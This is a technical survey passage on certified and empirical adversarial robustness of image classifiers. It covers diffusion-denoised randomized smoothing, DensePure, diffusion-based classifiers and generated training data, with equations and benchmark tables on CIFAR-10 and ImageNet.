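A neural network's exact vote shares are unknown, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability $p_A$, and they abstain unless this bound exceeds one half. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that this procedure labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. The number of copies also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 receive the same label, the bound on $p_A$ stays below 1 and the radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$.

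### Adding a denoiser

A classifier trained on clean images usually fails on images this noisy. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on noisy images and reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) left the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise of a known strength, not the attack, because the theorem guarantees that no attack within the certified radius can change the prediction.

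This denoiser raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet classifier at the same radius from 4% to 33%. When Salman and colleagues could not use the classifier's gradients and trained the denoiser with substitute classifiers instead, certified accuracy was 31%.

They also compared two ways to train the denoiser. One minimises the squared pixel error. The other minimises the classification loss between the label of the denoised image and the label $f(x)$ that the classifier gives the clean image:

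$$L_{\text{stab}}=\mathbb E\;\ell\big(F(D(x+\delta)),\,f(x)\big),$$

where $D$ is the denoiser, $F$ gives the classifier's probabilities and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. On CIFAR-10, training for the label gave higher certified accuracy than training for pixel error. As with ADBM and ADDT, a model that has to protect a label benefits from training that involves the classifier.

### A diffusion model as the denoiser

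Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. A diffusion model covers all levels, and Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used published diffusion models and classifiers without further training. The only adjustment is to find the step that matches the smoothing noise. Smoothing produces $x+\delta$, while a diffusion model expects $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. Multiplying the smoothed image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ makes the two agree if

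$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is measured on the diffusion model's pixel scale, which runs from −1 to 1. Noise of 0.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 is therefore 0.5 for the model, which gives $\bar\alpha_t=0.8$, or about step 145 on the standard linear schedule. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise only up to step 100, which is about 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 1, so even the lowest noise level in these experiments is higher than DiffPure's.

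Each noisy copy then goes through the diffusion network once, and the classifier labels the one-step estimate $\hat x_0$. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. At radius 0, an image counts toward certified accuracy if the procedure labels it correctly without abstaining.

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
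| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros occur because the certified radius cannot exceed about $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000 noisy copies. Adding more noise raises this limit but makes more images unrecognisable.

The certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5 was 14 percentage points higher than any earlier certified result. At radius 3, the method reached only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. Part of its success came from the classifier, which had 305 million parameters and was trained on a larger set of images. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on extra images reached 63.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. One trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 55.7%, less than the best earlier method without extra data (60.4%).

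A diffusion model trained on the full range of noise levels used for synthesis was also a better one-step denoiser than a model trained only at the level it had to remove. Carlini and colleagues trained several models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and measured a classifier's accuracy on images noised at $\sigma=0.5$ and then denoised. Accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only at that level, 68.1% with one trained at three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

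### One denoising step or many

Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers recognised one-step estimates more often than fully sampled images, although full sampling produces sharper and more realistic pictures. This is an example of the perception-distortion trade-off, because the one-step estimate approximates the posterior mean, while full sampling draws a sample from the posterior.

Their explanation is that the initial noisy image already contains all the information available to the network about the original. Each further step of ordinary sampling adds fresh noise, which can only destroy some of that information, and the network then has to fill in what was lost. In their examples with $\sigma=1$, one-step images are blurred but mostly faithful, while fully sampled ones contain convincing details that the original did not have. Such details can belong to another class, in which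 case part of the classification has in effect been determined at random during denoising.

The paper supports this with example images, not certified accuracies for full sampling. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic sampler that adds no fresh noise and evaluates the network 35 times, and the result narrows the explanation. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that two classifiers recognised after noising and denoising. ViT is the one trained on extra data.

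| Noise σ | Wide-ResNet, one step | Wide-ResNet, deterministic sampler | ViT, one step | ViT, deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| 0.5 | 64.0% | 73.0% | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| 1.0 | 35.8% | 53.8% | 50.8% | 54.0% |

Many steps were better than one in every case, so the harm in ordinary sampling seems to come from the fresh noise rather than the number of steps or the sharpness of the result. The gain was largest for the Wide-ResNet, which suggests this classifier handles blur badly. These figures are accuracies on single noisy copies, not certificates, but higher accuracy generally means a larger share of the vote.

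In the example with two possible images, +1 and −1, a sharp output can avoid the extra errors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024, a different team from ADBM's) point out in *Consistency Purification* that a deterministic denoising path never crosses zero in this case, so every positive noisy value ends at +1 and every negative one at −1. The sampler therefore returns the more likely image, which is as realistic as a posterior sample but leads to fewer wrong labels. Real images need not be so symmetrical, so the advantage may be smaller for them.

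### DensePure and voting over samples

DensePure appears to contradict the finding about one-step denoising, because it uses ordinary random sampling and reports better certificates. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, process each noisy copy as follows:

1. They run the reverse process 40 times from the same noisy copy, with ten denoising steps and fresh random draws each time.
2. The classifier labels all 40 results.
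3. The most common label becomes that copy's single vote in the smoothing procedure.

The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet with Xiao and colleagues' own run of the one-step method, using the same diffusion model and classifier.

| Radius | One step | DensePure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74.0% | 77.8% |
| 1.0 | 59.8% | 67.0% |
| 1.5 | 47.0% | 54.6% |
| 2.0 | 31.0% | 42.2% |
| 3.0 | 19.0% | 25.8% |

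The gain on CIFAR-10 is less certain. At radius 0.5, DensePure reached 64.6% certified accuracy. The one-step method reached 56.2% in this comparison but 63.0% in its original paper.

An experiment by Xiao and colleagues resolves the apparent conflict. When they used only one sample for each noisy copy, more denoising steps lowered certified accuracy, as Carlini and colleagues' account predicts, but when they used a vote across several samples, more steps raised it. Each sample may contain invented detail, but that detail differs between samples, so the vote can cancel its effect on the label.

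In the two-image example, suppose the noisy value is 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A single posterior sample has a 73% chance of being +1, while the majority of 40 samples is +1 more than 99% of the time. Voting therefore recovers the best guess from random samples. The classifier also receives only sharp images, which may be why the gain was larger with a Wide-ResNet. Certified accuracy with that classifier rose from 37% to 50% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75.

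Xiao and colleagues' theory starts from the distribution of the samples. For an input $x_a$, an exact reverse process returns the image $x$ with a probability density proportional to

$$p(x)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x_a\|_2^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the noise level. This favours images that are both common and close to the input. To describe which inputs are safe, they then assume that the purifier returns the single most probable image. Such an image can have the wrong label, as Blau and Michaeli's blank digits showed. The practical method avoids this problem because a vote on labels adds up the probabilities of all the images in each class.

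Voting cannot help if most of the samples show the wrong class. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested DensePure and a related method on 250 ImageNet images with noise of 1.0 or more. Increasing the number of votes from one to five raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy for both methods. The paper explains that voting concentrates predictions on the leading class, which strengthens the certificate for easy images.

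DensePure also needs far more computation. It performs 40 runs of ten steps on each noisy copy, or 400 network evaluations, so certifying one image with 10,000 copies takes four million evaluations instead of 10,000.

### Training for the certificate

Defenders can also adapt the classifier to the denoiser's output. When Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 classifiers on denoised images, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 55.7% to 63.8% for the Wide-ResNet and from 63.0% to 65.5% for the ViT. After this brief fine-tuning, the Wide-ResNet, which was trained only on CIFAR-10, did slightly better than the ViT had without fine-tuning.

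*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) fine-tunes the denoiser and distinguishes two kinds of error. In the first, the noise has erased too much of the image for any label to win a clear majority, and the procedure can abstain. In the second, the smoothed classifier confidently returns the wrong label because the denoiser keeps turning the noisy copies into the same wrong class, for instance when the background is typical of that class.

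The training rewards correct labels. If two noisy copies of an image receive the same wrong label, it also pushes one of them towards a different label. The denoiser learns to give varied outputs when it cannot recover the original. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.5$, fine-tuning the denoiser this way raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.6% to 53.3%. Fine-tuning only the classifier gave 52.7%, and fine-tuning both gave 53.5%, so adapting either model alone achieved most of the gain.

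Jeong and Shin combine several noise levels, which makes it useful to recognise doubtful cases. Their system starts at the highest level and accepts the result if one label has more than half of the votes. Otherwise it tries the next lower level. The certificate must then also rule out attacks that would give a different label more than half of the votes at one of the higher levels.

A system combining noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 with the fine-tuned denoiser correctly labelled 72.5% of ImageNet images without abstaining, compared with 30.6% at $\sigma=1$ alone. Certified accuracy at radius 2 rose only from 12.6% to 14.1%. At radius 0.5, the combined system's certified accuracy was 44.0%, well below the 61.4% for $\sigma=0.25$ alone, so a single low noise level works better for users who care only about small attacks.

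Newer work keeps the same basic design. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces part of the remaining loss to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, and trains the classifier on deliberately difficult versions of these errors. It claims the best l2 certified accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also builds its classifiers from diffusion denoising, but aims to vary the noise level between images. This requires care, because an attack that changes the image may also change the noise level. Jeong and Shin report that several earlier schemes of this kind did not give valid certificates.

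### Sharp images from a consistency model

For the denoiser in smoothing, Li and colleagues use a consistency model, which maps a noisy image directly to the end of the deterministic path. They consider the posterior mean too ambiguous to classify at high noise levels.

The first version of the consistency model produced realistic images that could differ in content from the originals, since training for synthesis does not require the two to match. The model was therefore fine-tuned to reduce the difference between purified and original images. With $\sigma=0.25$ on CIFAR-10, FID between purified and clean images was 60.3 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on pixel error raised it to about 100, while fine-tuning on LPIPS, which compares the internal features of an image-recognition network, lowered it to 20.5. Training on pixel error favours averages of plausible images, so it brought back the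 blur that the consistency model was meant to avoid.

Li and colleagues report an average gain of 5% in certified accuracy over the one-step diffusion estimate with the same amount of compute. Their supporting theorem is that the probability of a purified image being farther than $r$ from its original is at most the average distance divided by $r$. This is less informative than the reported gain because it holds for any purifier and does not involve the label.

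### Limits of the certificates

The certified radii are small for full-size photographs. An ImageNet picture at 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over them, alters each by only a third of a brightness step. An attack that changes every value by the full l-infinity limit of 4/255 has a length of about 6.1, twelve times the radius at which Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1%. Even a certificate of radius 3 covers a uniform change of only about two steps.

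A perturbation larger than the certified radius may or may not change the label. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for every larger perturbation some classifier with the same shares would change its answer. Kassis and colleagues object that attacks can exceed the certified radius and still be imperceptible. This matters particularly for attacks that shift or recolour parts of a picture, because these changes may be large in l2 distance but hard to notice.

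Certificates also require a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet system took 1.5 seconds to denoise and classify one image, so 10,000 noisy copies would take about four hours on one graphics card. Prediction without a certificate needs fewer copies, but the system abstains more often when it uses fewer. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause abstentions, even within the certified radius, by choosing a change that leaves the top two labels nearly tied.

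The guarantee applies to the majority vote over many noisy copies of an image, not to a system that purifies each image once. DiffPure, as usually run, therefore has no certificate, even though it also uses a diffusion model to remove Gaussian noise.

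## Generative models used as the classifier

A purifier leaves the final decision to a separate classifier, and an attacker can still exploit that classifier's mistakes. A generative model can instead make the decision itself. If it has learned how probable an image $x$ is under each label $y$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of every label:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_c p(x\mid c)\,p(c)} .$$

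When all labels are equally common, a generative classifier should choose the label under which the image is most probable. Such a classifier ought to be hard to fool, because the attacker has to make a photograph of a cat more probable as a picture of a dog than as a picture of a cat. The idea worked on handwritten digits but failed in early tests on natural images. Diffusion models have given much better results, though they need far more computation than an ordinary classifier.

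### Analysis by synthesis on handwritten digits

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained ten variational autoencoders, one for each digit. Their method, analysis by synthesis, classifies an image as follows:

1. For each digit, it tries 8,000 random codes and keeps the one whose decoded image fits the input best.
2. It improves this code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
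3. It scores each digit by the fit of its final image and chooses the digit with the highest score.

Apart from a constant, the score for digit $c$ is

$$\ell_c(x)=\max_z\left[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_c(z)-x\|_2^2-K(z)\right],$$

where $G_c(z)$ is the image decoded from the code $z$ and $K(z)$ is a penalty on unusual codes. An autoencoder normally has an encoder that finds the code in one pass, but Schott and colleagues did not use it at test time because an attacker could fool it like any other network. The search resembles Defense-GAN's, except that the quality of the fit decides the label and no further classifier is involved.

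Because the score depends on a distance, we can prove a minimum size for any attack that changes the label. Ignoring the penalty, let $r$ be the distance from the image to the nearest one that its own digit's decoder can produce, and $d$ the distance to the nearest one from any other decoder. An attack of length $\epsilon$ can raise $r$ and lower $d$ by at most $\epsilon$ each, so the label cannot change while $\epsilon<(d-r)/2$. With the penalty included, the guaranteed l2 distance on MNIST averaged 0.690, compared with 0.48 for an earlier certified defence. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the nearest image for every digit.

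The table gives accuracy under the most effective of many attacks on each image. The second version of the method first rounds each pixel to black or white.

| Model | Clean accuracy | l2, limit 1.5 | l-infinity, limit 0.3 | At most 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network with rounding | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
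| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis with rounding | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Without rounding, the method is by far the most robust to l2 attacks, but it fails under l-infinity attack. An l-infinity change of 0.3 on MNIST images can have an l2 length of 8.4, far beyond the l2 limit. Rounding raises l-infinity accuracy to 77%, but an ordinary network with rounding already reaches 64%. Much of the gain therefore comes from MNIST pixels being nearly all black or white.

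The search also prevents an attacker from computing gradients in the usual way, which Schott and colleagues acknowledge may give their model an unfair advantage. They tried to compensate with numerically estimated gradients, attacks that use only the predicted label, and an attack that pulls the image towards the best reconstruction from a wrong digit. Many of the successful adversarial examples looked to people like a mix of two digits, which suggests that the model relies on the same shapes that people use to recognise digits. On CIFAR-10, however, a preliminary version classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly.

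### Why likelihood gives the label so little weight

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, looked for the reason that success on digits did not carry over to photographs. They used a normalising flow, a generative model built from invertible steps that can compute the exact likelihood of any image. Maximising the likelihood of an image and its label together means maximising

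$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(x)+\log p(y\mid x).$$

A model that treats all ten classes as equally likely for every image loses only $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits per image on the second term. Their CIFAR-10 model reached 3.47 bits per colour value, or about 10,700 bits per image. The label therefore accounts for about 0.03% of the objective, so a model can describe images very well while learning little about classes.

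Their first CIFAR-10 model classified 56.8% of images correctly. Adding a separate classification loss raised accuracy to 83.2%, but the model then described the images slightly less well, needing 3.54 bits per value. The same trade-off appeared on MNIST, where accuracy rose from 96.9% to 99.0% and the bits needed per value rose from 0.95 to 1.10.

#### Attacks that the likelihood does not reveal

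Fetaya and colleagues also let the model reject any image whose likelihood was below a threshold, so an attack had to cause a wrong label and pass this check. One attack, which used only the model's decisions, started from a real image of another class and moved towards the image under attack. It never succeeded on MNIST within an l2 limit of 1.5, but it succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, even with a limit of 0.13. A gradient-based attack succeeded on 3% to 6% of the CIFAR-10 images, so testing with that attack alone would have made the model look robust.

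To explain the difference, the researchers blended pairs of images from different classes in gradually changing proportions. For digits, the likelihood dropped partway between the two images, and only 0.5% of pairs stayed above the threshold throughout. For CIFAR-10, every blend stayed above the threshold, and the blends had a slightly higher likelihood on average than real photographs. An attack on CIFAR-10 could therefore move from one class to another without passing through an image with a low likelihood under the model.

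They then placed MNIST digits on backgrounds taken from CIFAR-10. The model still labelled 98% of these images correctly, but blends again remained probable throughout. The digits were as easy to tell apart as before, so the likely cause is the large variation in the backgrounds, which is unrelated to the class.

#### A nearly perfect model that fails

A more accurate model does not necessarily solve the problem. Fetaya and colleagues constructed a case in which the model is almost perfect and still easy to attack. Nearly all images of class 0 lie in a thin shell just outside a ball of radius 1, and a small fraction lie inside the ball. A far smaller fraction of class 1 lies inside the ball, and the rest lies far away. The model describes class 1 exactly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell.

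In high dimensions, nearly all of this volume is in the shell. The model therefore places far too little of class 0 inside the ball, so it labels images there as class 1. An attacker only has to push an image from the shell into the ball.

For example, with 3,072 dimensions, a shell 0.01 thick, and fractions of one in 10,000 for class 0 and one in 100 million for class 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model is only about 0.001 nats. Yet inside the ball, class 1 is about 190,000 times as likely as class 0 under the model, while class 0 is actually 10,000 times as likely as class 1. The attack raises the image's likelihood, so no likelihood threshold can detect it. The example rules out any general guarantee based only on how closely the model matches the data, but it is artificial and does not show that real models fail for this reason.

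### Classifying with a diffusion model

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, returned to Bayes' rule with a diffusion model that receives the label as an extra input. Computing its exact likelihood is difficult, but the errors it makes in predicting noise give a lower bound:

$$\log p(x\mid y)\;\ge\;-\mathbb E_{\epsilon,t}\left[w_t\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\right\|_2^2\right]+C,$$

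where $w_t$ is the weight on noise level $t$ and $C$ is a small constant. To classify an image, the method adds noise at many levels and runs the network with each possible label. It then chooses the label with the smallest weighted error. A lower bound can replace the likelihood here only if it falls short by about the same amount for every label.

This diffusion classifier had 93.55% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 35.94% robust accuracy under an l-infinity attack with a limit of 8/255. Chen and colleagues also worked out the classifier that a perfect diffusion model would give, and it kept 100% accuracy under the same attack. However, their perfect model has the lowest possible error on the test images as well as the training images. It already contains the clean original of every attacked image, with its label, so the 100% is weak evidence of robustness on new images.

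#### Raising the likelihood first

The full method, the robust diffusion classifier (RDC), first changes the image to make it more probable. It minimises the diffusion model's error without a label,

$$\min_{\hat x}\;\mathbb E_{\epsilon,t}\left[w_t\left\|\epsilon_\theta(\hat x_t,t)-\epsilon\right\|_2^2\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le\frac{8}{255},$$

and then classifies $\hat x$. It takes five gradient steps, each using one randomly chosen noise level. A smaller limit on the change left too much of the attack in place, while a larger one could move the image into another class.

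Chen and colleagues tested 512 CIFAR-10 images and set the l2 limit at 0.5. StAdv is the attack that shifts pixels. The table includes SBGC, a 2021 classifier that also applies Bayes' rule to a diffusion model but computes the likelihood by numerical integration.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | l-infinity | l2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on l-infinity attacks | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
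| DiffPure | 90.97% | 44.53% | 72.65% | 12.89% |
| SBGC | 95.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Likelihood step with an ordinary classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
| RDC | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

SBGC's complete failure shows that Bayes' rule and a good diffusion model are not enough for robustness. Unlike SBGC, the diffusion classifier averages its errors over many noisy versions of the image, which makes its scores change more gradually. Its StAdv result needs some caution, because its accuracy under attack exactly equals its clean accuracy, which may mean that the attack is badly suited to the defence.

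#### Exact gradients for one step only

RDC's robust accuracy of 75.67% comes from AutoAttack with BPDA. The likelihood step is a purifier, and BPDA has greatly overestimated the robustness of other purifiers. Computing the exact gradient requires second derivatives, and Chen and colleagues had only enough memory to do this for a version with one likelihood step instead of five. That version had 69.53% robust accuracy under exact gradients and 69.92% under BPDA.

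Chen and colleagues conclude that BPDA is sufficient for evaluating RDC. The agreement is encouraging, but the approximation could worsen over five steps. Checkpointing should make a stronger test feasible, but until someone runs one, RDC's lead over adversarial training under l-infinity attack depends on BPDA. Under exact gradients, the one-step version scored slightly lower than adversarial training, by about seven images.

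Two other attacks did no better than BPDA. One searched for adversarial examples that already had a high likelihood, so that the first stage would leave them unchanged, and RDC kept 77.54% accuracy against it. The other averaged gradients over up to ten runs, which made no difference on 64 images. RDC's gradients varied much less between runs than DiffPure's.

How much randomness matters depends on the classifier that follows the likelihood step. With an ordinary classifier, robust accuracy fell from 71.68% to 2.34% when each step averaged over all noise levels instead of using a random one. With the same change, an RDC version with a slower network lost less robust accuracy, falling from 80.07% to 73.24%, while its clean accuracy rose from 88.18% to 93.16%. The diffusion classifier therefore seems to add robustness of its own, although these figures also come from BPDA.

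On CIFAR-100, RDC's robust accuracy was 53.12%, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network and 7.81% for DiffPure. DiffPure's clean accuracy was only 39.06%, probably because its noise erases the small differences between similar classes. RDC had no clear lead on larger photographs from nine broad ImageNet categories. It scored 58.40%, compared with 56.64% for adversarial training, a difference of four or five images out of 256.

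#### The cost of comparing every label

The basic classifier needs one network evaluation for every combination of noise level and label. With ten classes, RDC took 9.86 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network and 0.60 for DiffPure. Chen and colleagues reduced this to 1.43 seconds with a "multi-head" network that predicts the noise for all labels in one pass, but that is still more than 100 times as long as the adversarially trained network takes. Checking fewer noise levels saves more time and hardly affects clean accuracy, but lowers robust accuracy considerably.

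### Weights for likelihood and weights for sample quality

The weights $w_t$ determine how much each noise level counts towards the label. The likelihood bound fixes them, but developers usually train with other weights because these produce better images. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compared several weightings using the same pretrained EDM model and 512 clean CIFAR-10 images.

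| Weights used for classification | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Likelihood bound | 44.53% |
| Equal weights | 85.76% |
| DDPM weights | 90.23% |
| EDM's own training weights | 94.92% |

For an error measured on the estimated clean image, the likelihood weight is roughly the gap between neighbouring noise levels divided by the cube of the noise level. With equal gaps, an error at noise level 0.1 gets 1,000 times the weight of the same error at noise level 1. At low noise, nearly all of the image's content is still visible, so the network's estimate hardly depends on the label. This fits the finding that the label accounts for a tiny part of an image's likelihood. EDM's training weights place more emphasis on middle noise levels, where the label can help the network fill in missing content.

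Another explanation, from Chen and colleagues, is that classification works best with the weights used in training, since those determine where the network is accurate. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because they tested only a model trained with EDM's weights. Training a second model with the likelihood weights and repeating the comparison would help to decide between them. With the training weights, the scores also no longer come strictly from a bound on the likelihood, so Bayes' rule motivates the method but does not prove it correct.

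### Certificates for diffusion classifiers

The same 2024 paper proves that a diffusion classifier's probabilities change at no more than a fixed rate $L$ as the image changes. The proof uses the Gaussian noise in the scores, which smooths the network's output. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the two leading labels, no perturbation shorter than $(p_A-p_B)/2L$ can change the prediction.

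This certificate is very weak. Even with complete certainty about the label, the radius cannot exceed 0.39, and on real images it averaged only 0.0002. The rate depends on the sum of $w_t/\sigma_t$, where $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise and $w_t$ is the weight given to it, so low noise levels dominate. Giving no weight to noise of 0.5 or less raised the average radius to 0.156. Chen and colleagues point out that this makes robustness easier to prove but may reduce it in reality, because the classifier then uses only noisier images.

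They obtained larger radii by combining a diffusion classifier with randomised smoothing. Their version labels each noisy copy directly:

1. It estimates the clean image from the noisy copy without using a label.
2. It adds more noise to the copy, at many levels.
3. For each label, the diffusion model estimates the clean image from these noisier versions.
4. The label whose estimates come closest to the first one wins.

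The table compares its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with DensePure's.

| Method | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| Smoothed diffusion classifier | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

The diffusion classifier achieved this without the extra images used to train DensePure's classifier, and with a tenth as many noisy copies. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 38.3%, compared with 29.3% for DensePure.

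Such certificates take too much computation for everyday use. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten labels takes 100 million network evaluations. The paper's total is ten times as high, which does not match these settings. Using only 100 noise levels reduced the lead over DensePure at radius 0.75 to 0.4 points. On ImageNet, the method discards unlikely labels early, but one image still takes about 100,000 seconds, or more than a day, on one graphics card. Chen and colleagues recommend the original diffusion classifier for practical use, despite its weaker certificate.

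### Training one network to label and generate

A single network can also learn classification and image generation together. An ordinary classifier computes a score $f_y(x)$ for each label, and adding the same number to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The joint energy-based model (JEM), which Grathwohl and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses this freedom to give the image itself an energy, and so a probability:

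$$E(x)=-\log\sum_y e^{f_y(x)} .$$

*Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes the training, which maximises $\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x)$. The first term is the usual classification objective. For the second term, each training update runs about 20 Langevin steps on images saved from earlier updates.

Robustness is a reported benefit of joint training, but the benefit was small in Chen and colleagues' 2023 tests. JEM had 92.90% clean accuracy, 8.20% robust accuracy under l-infinity attack and 26.37% under l2 attack. HybViT, which combines a standard classifier with diffusion training, had 95.90% clean accuracy and no robustness to either attack. Both models learn to classify from clean images, and learning to generate images evidently did little to correct their decision boundaries.

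*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) therefore adds the attacked image $\tilde x$ to the joint model:

$$p(x,\tilde x,y)=p(y\mid\tilde x,x)\,p(\tilde x\mid x)\,p(x).$$

The first factor corresponds to adversarial training for the label. The second is based on the observation that attacked images tend to have higher energy than clean ones, and training reduces this difference. If this succeeds, attacked images can no longer be detected by their low likelihood, so the network has to label them correctly.

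Chen and colleagues' experiments with the multi-head network show that a model can generate good images and still classify poorly. The network had an FID of 3.13 or 3.14 when trained in the usual way, almost the same as a conventional diffusion model. But it reached only about 60% accuracy as a classifier on CIFAR-10, because it predicted nearly the same noise for every label.

Training the multi-head network with a classification loss alone raised its test accuracy to 82.48%, but its robust accuracy was zero and the images it generated looked like noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that removing noise requires a network to learn robust features, and that training with a classification loss alone does not. They instead trained the network to copy a conventional diffusion model's noise predictions for every label, which preserved both its ability to generate images and its robustness as a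 classifier.

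## Generated images as training data for robust classifiers

A generative model can also supply extra images for adversarial training. The trained classifier then runs without the generative model, at its usual speed and with no added randomness. Generated images have raised the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks by more than ten percentage points since 2020.

### Why adversarial training needs more data

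A robust classifier has to correctly label each image and every permitted altered version of it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, even for simple data, this can take far more training examples than ordinary classification, whatever the training method or type of model.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and adversarially trained networks tend to memorise them. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on these images alone for 400 passes. Its robust accuracy on test images peaked at 54.37% after about 90 passes and fell to 45.29% by the end, while its training loss approached zero.

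Extra images can help even without reliable labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split a classifier's error under attack into its error on clean images and the rate at which attacks change its predictions. Training can reduce the second part without correct labels. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) argues that more data can lower an adversarially trained model's accuracy on clean images.

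Researchers first took extra training images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures. The best CIFAR-10 network reached 65.87% robust accuracy with these images, compared with 57.14% without them. The collection's owners later withdrew it because it contained offensive images, which made a substitute more useful.

### From generator to classifier

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, used a generator trained only on the original training set. With some later refinements by Wang and colleagues, the method works as follows:

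1. The researchers train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. They generate a million or more new images.
3. They label each new image with the ordinary classifier's prediction. If the generator takes a class as its input, they use that class instead.
4. They may filter the images. To obtain one million, Wang and colleagues generated five million, scored them with an ordinary classifier and kept the top 20% in each class.
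5. They run adversarial training on batches that mix real and generated images.

If $\alpha$ is the weight on real images, the training objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,\hat y)\Big],$$

where $\hat y$ is the label from step 3. The attacks come from the inner maximum, as in ordinary adversarial training, so the generator only has to produce clean images.

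Generated images can improve robustness even when many of their labels are wrong. Gowal and colleagues usually labelled the images with a classifier that was 95.68% accurate, and their large network reached 63.58% robust accuracy. With a labelling classifier that was only 74.47% accurate, the network still reached 59.83%, above the previous record of 57.14% for training without external data.

A generator can help even when it is trained on only the same 50,000 images as the classifier. It fills in plausible images between the existing ones, and a classifier cannot easily memorise millions of them. A generator trained on more photographs helps more. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Wang and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40% with a generator trained on TinyImageNet alone, and to 31.30% with one trained on the whole of ImageNet.

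### Choosing a generator

Gowal and colleagues generated one million images with each of several models and trained the same type of network on each set. Networks of this type trained without generated images had an average robust accuracy of 54.44%.

| Source of the extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE, a variational autoencoder | 26.44 | 55.51% |
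| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
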